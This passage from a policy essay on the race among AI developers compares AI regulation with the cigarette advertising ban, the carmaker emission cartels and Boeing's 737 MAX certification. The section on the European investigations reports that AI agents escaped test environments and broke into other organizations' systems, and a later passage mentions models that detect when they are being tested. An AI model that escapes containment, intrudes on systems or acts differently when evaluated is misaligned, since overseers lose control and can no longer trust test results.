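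A race makes such rules hard to agree on, because the evidence that would reassure a rival could also help it compete. In METR's October assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it described for the embedded team. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but OpenAI has to take them largely on trust.

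An official with the power to compel evidence can read and compare both companies' secret records, then tell each company only whether the other is obeying the law. Unlike an auditor, the official can also punish a company for lying. This would give the companies the confidence in each other's compliance that a private deal lacks.

Legal powers are useful only if officials understand the records they obtain and want to act on them. Few people can judge whether a training log is complete, and AI companies pay most of them far more than a government would. An administration that prefers cooperation to regulation may also leave its powers unused. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions, and the same is true of an official's findings.

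The best arrangement is probably for private experts to work inside the company, with a regulator that can order the company to answer them. Under a law like the one Amodei proposes, OpenAI couldn't simply narrow Apollo's access halfway through an investigation.

### The European investigations

The first serious use of legal powers against the two leaders may come from Europe. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

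Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and it can fine a company that refuses or gives false answers. No embedded evaluator has these powers. The Commission has authority over the two American companies because they sell their models in Europe. It would have much less power over a Chinese developer that earned nothing there, even if Europeans could download its models.

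Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before the model goes on the market, and the OpenAI model in the Hugging Face incident was unreleased and being tested. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents broke into real systems. But OpenAI had meant to keep the test isolated, so a court would have to decide whether an accident can turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. A company would have a weaker claim to the exemption if the model that escaped was already on the market.

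Whether European law covers models used only inside a company matters more for the race than any fine would. If the lawyers are right that it doesn't, European inspectors can examine what Anthropic and OpenAI sell but not the unreleased models the companies use to build the next generation. Legislators could close this gap by explicitly covering internal use, as Amodei proposes for the United States.

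Slow enforcement is also a problem. A formal investigation that opened in December would begin about five months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July. That delay is longer than most of the secret head starts that are tolerable in Fudenberg and Koh's example at intermediate levels of danger, and longer than the lead that one American developer usually has over the next.

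## What happened when law met rivalry in other industries

Governments have had to restrain small groups of powerful rivals before. American cigarette makers competed for smokers through television advertising. Carmakers in the United States and Germany worked together on pollution controls, and regulators accused both groups of holding the technology back. Boeing rushed to compete with a new Airbus plane while the law required the government to approve every design.

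### The ban on cigarette commercials

If advertising mostly moves smokers from one brand to another, cigarette companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each earn 100 when neither advertises. A campaign costs 20 and takes 30 in profit from a rival that stays silent, but if both advertise, the campaigns cancel out:

| | B stays silent | B advertises |
|---|---|---|
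| **A stays silent** | 100, 100 | 70, 110 |
| **A advertises** | 110, 70 | 80, 80 |

When both companies advertise, each earns 80. A law against advertising would raise that to 100 each. The companies could also agree to stop, but either would gain 10 by breaking the agreement, and they would risk an antitrust suit by making one.

By 1969 television advertising had become less attractive to cigarette companies. From 1968 broadcasters had to run one anti-smoking advertisement for every four cigarette advertisements (Tremblay and Tremblay, 1999, *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*). The Federal Communications Commission then proposed to ban cigarette commercials from radio and television. In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that all nine American manufacturers were prepared to end broadcast advertising by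 September 1970. Time's *Tobacco* described the offer as close to an unconditional surrender. Congress passed a ban, which took effect on January 2, 1971.

Others thought the companies had benefited from the ban. A 1979 article on the Cato Institute's website calls it one of the "neater examples" of an industry using regulation for its own purposes, and notes that the anti-smoking spots went off the air along with the commercials. According to Mother Jones, Cullman realized that new companies could hardly afford to launch a brand without television, and industry lawyers inserted a clause overriding state law, which became a key defense against lawsuits. The Supreme Court later ruled that the clause blocked some of these suits but not all. The companies were choosing between this law and an FCC ban that offered them nothing, so their support doesn't prove they would have wanted a ban without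 that threat.

Qi (2013), in *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, found that the industry's advertising spending fell sharply after the ban but passed its old level within five years. In Qi's model, 74% of the rebound comes from the way competition among the firms developed over time and 26% from learning. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) found that the money moved to print. In the invented example, if a print campaign also costs 20 and takes only 25 from a rival that doesn't advertise, each company still does better by advertising, and both end up back at 80.

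Studies disagree about whether the ban raised the industry's profits. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, concluded that it did, and that it reduced competition. Mitchell and Mulherin (1988) reached a similar conclusion from tobacco companies' share prices, but Johnson and colleagues (1991) and Lamdin (1999), also using share prices, found no evidence of a gain. If profits did rise even though advertising soon cost the companies as much as before, the most likely reason is that they competed less on price.

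There is less evidence on entry and market shares. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers stuck to their usual brands more after the ban, which would protect established companies from newcomers. But it also found that smokers became more sensitive to price, which would help a newcomer willing to sell cheaply.

Weaker competition may even have improved public health. Tremblay and Tremblay argue that it reduced smoking by raising cigarette prices, an effect that earlier researchers missed because they studied only whether commercials made people smoke. Broader advertising bans leave companies fewer places to shift their spending. Saffer and Chaloupka estimate in *Tobacco Advertising* that comprehensive bans can cut tobacco consumption by 6.3%, while a ban on outdoor advertising alone would probably change little.

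Restricting rivalry can also stop companies from competing to be safer. *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (*Regulation*, 1986) argues that cigarette makers were rapidly improving their designs in response to medical warnings until federal limits on advertising claims removed the incentive. That competition resembles Amodei's Race to the Top, but it is a discouraging example because researchers later found that the filtered and low-tar cigarettes companies had promoted as milder were not meaningfully safer.

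AI companies have much more to lose from a slowdown than cigarette companies had from the ban on cigarette commercials. The economist Motta argues that an advertising ban is more likely to raise profits in a mature industry, where products are similar and advertising does little to expand total demand. A better AI model does expand demand, because it can do work that no earlier model could. Anthropic and OpenAI will therefore probably be less eager for a limit on capabilities than Philip Morris was for the advertising ban, unless they take the danger of AI seriously.

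The ban was also much easier to enforce than a limit on AI would be. Anyone with a television could notice an illegal commercial, and broadcasters had a reason to refuse one because they needed government licenses. The public can't see a training run. Companies that rent out computing power could refuse to host illegal runs, but only for developers that don't own their data centers.

Spending could rebound in the same way under an AI law that limited only the size of training runs, because companies could spend the money on better data, more experiments or running existing models for longer on each question. SB 27 limits frontier research as a whole, which leaves fewer ways around it.

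The cigarette companies later sought antitrust immunity as part of a proposed legal settlement with the government. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff calculated that about two thirds of any extra revenue from closer coordination would go to the manufacturers. The FTC told Congress that the industry had not shown it needed an exemption, and asked whether each company could comply by itself, as each had with the broadcast ban.

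### American carmakers and the Clean Air Act

A driver who pays for a pollution control gets almost none of the benefit, because everyone breathes the same air. A carmaker that installs one voluntarily therefore raises its costs without making its cars more attractive. It also shows regulators that the device works, and they may then require it on every car. This gives carmakers as a group a reason to prevent any one of them from installing it first.

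In 1955 American carmakers began sharing their patents on pollution controls under a joint agreement. Time reported in 1969 that the federal government had encouraged them to cooperate, but that the Justice Department was now accusing them of working together as far back as 1953 to hinder the technology. The department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing the devices.

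The companies denied this, and no court ever decided whether it was true. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, according to the opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970). The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting anything. In later private and state lawsuits, the plaintiffs conceded they were not trying to prove any specific delay, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. The case is therefore good evidence that competitors can be accused of using safety cooperation as a cover, but weak evidence of how much time the public lost.

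The settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from making joint statements to regulators, as Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981) describes. The court loosened these terms in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which allowed lawful joint research and joint statements to regulators but kept for another five years the ban on agreements to delay installing emission controls. A similar ban would prevent AI companies from agreeing to hold back a safety technique, but each company could still hold one back on its own.

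It also did nothing for cars already on the road. Twenty-two states and several localities asked the courts to make the companies fit those cars with pollution controls. An appeals court refused in 1976 because the harm was "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense" (Environmental Law Reporter, *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, 1976). Antitrust law could restore competition among the carmakers, but that gave none of them a reason to reduce pollution.

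Congress supplied that reason in the Clean Air Act of 1970. The act required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxide a year later. Carmakers objected that they didn't have the technology. A company that sold cars that didn't meet the standard faced a fine of up to $10,000 per car, roughly three times the average price of a new one. No carmaker could pay such a fine and still make a profit. Anthropic, by contrast, takes in the equivalent of California's maximum fine in minutes.

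The act also held every carmaker to the same standard, so a company that spent money on cleaner engines no longer lost customers to one that didn't. Most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year, five years after Congress passed the law.

But regulators extended the deadlines in 1973, and Congress later extended them further. The full cut in unburned fuel took effect with 1980 models, five years late, and the cut in carbon monoxide with 1981 models, six years late. Congress also weakened the limit on nitrogen oxide. Even so, emission standards have substantially reduced pollution from American transport, according to research cited in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

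Two features of that success would be hard to repeat with AI. Smog does harm every year, so a standard that arrives five years late still prevents most of the later harm, but an AI limit that late might come after the race is over. Engineers could also measure exhaust in grams per mile, while nobody can yet measure the danger of an AI system so precisely.

### German carmakers and the small tanks

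German carmakers later had a public standard and still cooperated to do less. In 2007 the European Union announced that it would cut the nitrogen oxide limit for new diesel cars from 0.18 to 0.08 grams per kilometer, starting in 2014. Large diesel cars could meet the new limit by spraying the exhaust with AdBlue, a fluid that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The fluid's tank takes up trunk space. Carmakers wanted owners to refill it only at the annual service, so a car with a small tank had to use the fluid sparingly and polluted more.

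From June 2009 to October 2014, BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen coordinated the sizes of their tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that reduces diesel emissions, and the distances between refills, according to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021). Each company feared that a rival would fit a bigger tank, and they wanted to avoid an "arms race" over tank sizes, even though that race would have made cars cleaner.

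Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that the tanks in European diesel cars held 16 liters on average and needed to hold about 13 more. At €42 per liter, the extra capacity would have cost about €550 per car, and buyers would have paid €231 to avoid losing the trunk space. On the road, the tested cars emitted three times the legal limit on average, and almost three quarters of the models exceeded it.

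Each company could have broken the rule by itself, so it may seem odd that they needed to coordinate. The explanation in the paper is that breaking it together reduced the expected penalty. Here is a simple version with invented numbers:

| Who fits small tanks | Each violator's extra profit | Expected penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Both companies | 3 | 2 | 1 |

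A company that cheats alone takes customers from its honest rival, so its profit rises more than if both cheated. But the rival then has a reason to report it, regulators can see that its tank is unusually small, and it takes all the blame if they catch it. If both cheat, neither wants to report the other, and a government may hesitate to punish a whole industry. An expected antitrust fine of more than 1 would make cheating together unprofitable.

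By the paper's estimates, the real scheme reduced the three companies' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million. National governments enforced the European limits, and the car industry provides 11% of Germany's manufacturing jobs, so the companies had some reason to expect leniency from the German government.

Anthropic and OpenAI could be in a similar position. The American government might close one company that broke a speed limit, but would probably be more reluctant to close both leaders and let Google, or China, take their place. If both companies expected this, they could find it safer to break the law together than alone. A legislature could reduce this temptation by fixing the penalty in advance and rewarding the first company to report a violation. Daimler avoided a €727 million fine by revealing the cartel, although it did so only after inspectors had visited.

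The European Commission fined the other two companies €875 million in 2021, the first time it had treated limits on technical development alone as a cartel. Margrethe Vestager, its competition chief, said the companies had the technology to clean emissions "beyond what was legally required", as DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reported. Alé-Chilet and colleagues think the companies fell short of the legal requirement. The two accounts differ partly because the cars had passed the official laboratory tests and because national governments were responsible for judging whether they complied with the emission limits.

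Ale-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate that the coordination cost society a net €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion, after counting the benefits to carmakers and buyers. The fine before discounts was €2.7 billion, which is within that range, but the companies paid between 16% and 56% of the estimated cost. They paid nothing until 2021, seven years after the coordination ended.

Better testing seems to have worked faster. When Europe replaced its old laboratory test, the three companies' emissions on the road fell from 2.8 times the limit to about 1.45 times. The new test may not be the only cause, since the change followed the scandal over Volkswagen's test-cheating software. AI developers have a similar problem with models that detect when they are being tested, even if nobody programmed those models to cheat.

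The Commission's letter also lists forms of cooperation that the Commission saw no reason to act against. The companies had developed dosing software together, standardized the filler neck, set minimum quality requirements for parts and prepared joint positions on future laws. In most of these cases, each company remained free to do better than the others. By that logic, AI companies could share a test for dangerous capabilities, but could not agree to take no more precautions than the test required.

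An agreement to slow AI would restrict the dangerous product instead of the safety device, so its effect on the public could be the opposite of the German cartel's. But officials may struggle to tell a dangerous product from a safety device. A model that can find security flaws, for example, helps both attackers and defenders, so an agreement to withhold it would delay both.

### Boeing, Airbus and the 737 MAX

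Aviation is the most relevant of these industries because Amodei modeled his June proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners, and neither can sell a new design until regulators certify it as safe. Under this system, American passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person. But two new Boeing aircraft crashed abroad during that time, partly because of decisions Boeing made while trying to catch up with Airbus.

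In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with new engines that were expected to use about 15% less fuel. Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken years longer. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. Half of the Boeing jets were to be a new-engine version of the 737 that Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing launched that aircraft, the 737 MAX, the next month.

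Boeing and Airbus could in theory have agreed to take more time, though there is no sign that they considered it. Such an agreement would have made airlines wait longer for cheaper flights, and competition authorities on both sides of the Atlantic would have had an easy case against them.

The way certification worked also encouraged Boeing to modify an old design. The FAA could approve the MAX by amending a certificate it had issued in 1967, which required less work than approving a new aircraft. Airlines would save money if their 737 pilots could fly the MAX without training in a simulator. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training, so it had a large financial reason to make the MAX seem similar to earlier 737s.

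The new engines were larger, and Boeing mounted them farther forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's involvement. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know this, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

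Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA has long delegated such work because it has too few engineers to check every part of an aircraft, and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. But the employees' salaries and careers depended on Boeing. The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation of the MAX cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the employees in this role who responded reported that they perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that competition with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect the schedule.

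In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, and 157 people died. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States followed two days later.

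Rivalry doesn't fully explain the disaster. Airbus was in the same race, also modified an old design under a certification system, and had no comparable disaster. Boeing could have connected MCAS to both of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors and still competed. Competition made shortcuts more tempting, and because the regulator had delegated certification work to Boeing, an independent reviewer was less likely to catch them.

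The market did punish Boeing, as Sacks would predict:

| Airliners delivered | Boeing | Airbus |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 |

The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing about $20 billion. In 2021 the company also agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA, most of it as compensation to airlines and victims' families. Boeing could afford to pay, and investigators could trace the crashes to its software. Liability therefore had a better chance of deterring recklessness here than it would with an AI catastrophe, but it still didn't prevent the crashes.

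Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law kept delegation but tried to make it more independent:

- The FAA must approve each company employee who does certification work on its behalf.
- Managers who interfere with those employees face fines.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can act without the pilot.
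- The FAA must review the critical features of a new design itself before it can delegate work on them.

The same law barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew to problems. Two new versions of the MAX missed the deadline. Congress exempted them that month because Boeing warned that it might otherwise have to cancel one of them, but on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements. An AI regulator could expect the same argument whenever a deadline threatened to put one of the two leading companies behind the other.

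Amodei's plan avoids one weakness of the old system, since embedded evaluators would work for outside organizations, not the developer. It could still reproduce another weakness if a law required 60 days of testing for a new model but much less for an update. The company that was behind would then have reason to call its next model an update, much as Boeing chose to amend an old certificate.

The FAA has also limited how fast Boeing can build planes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died, but the FAA barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAX jets a month until its quality control improved, and raised the limit in October 2025. The limit applied only to Boeing, so Airbus could keep expanding. The FAA could enforce it by counting the jets that left the factory.
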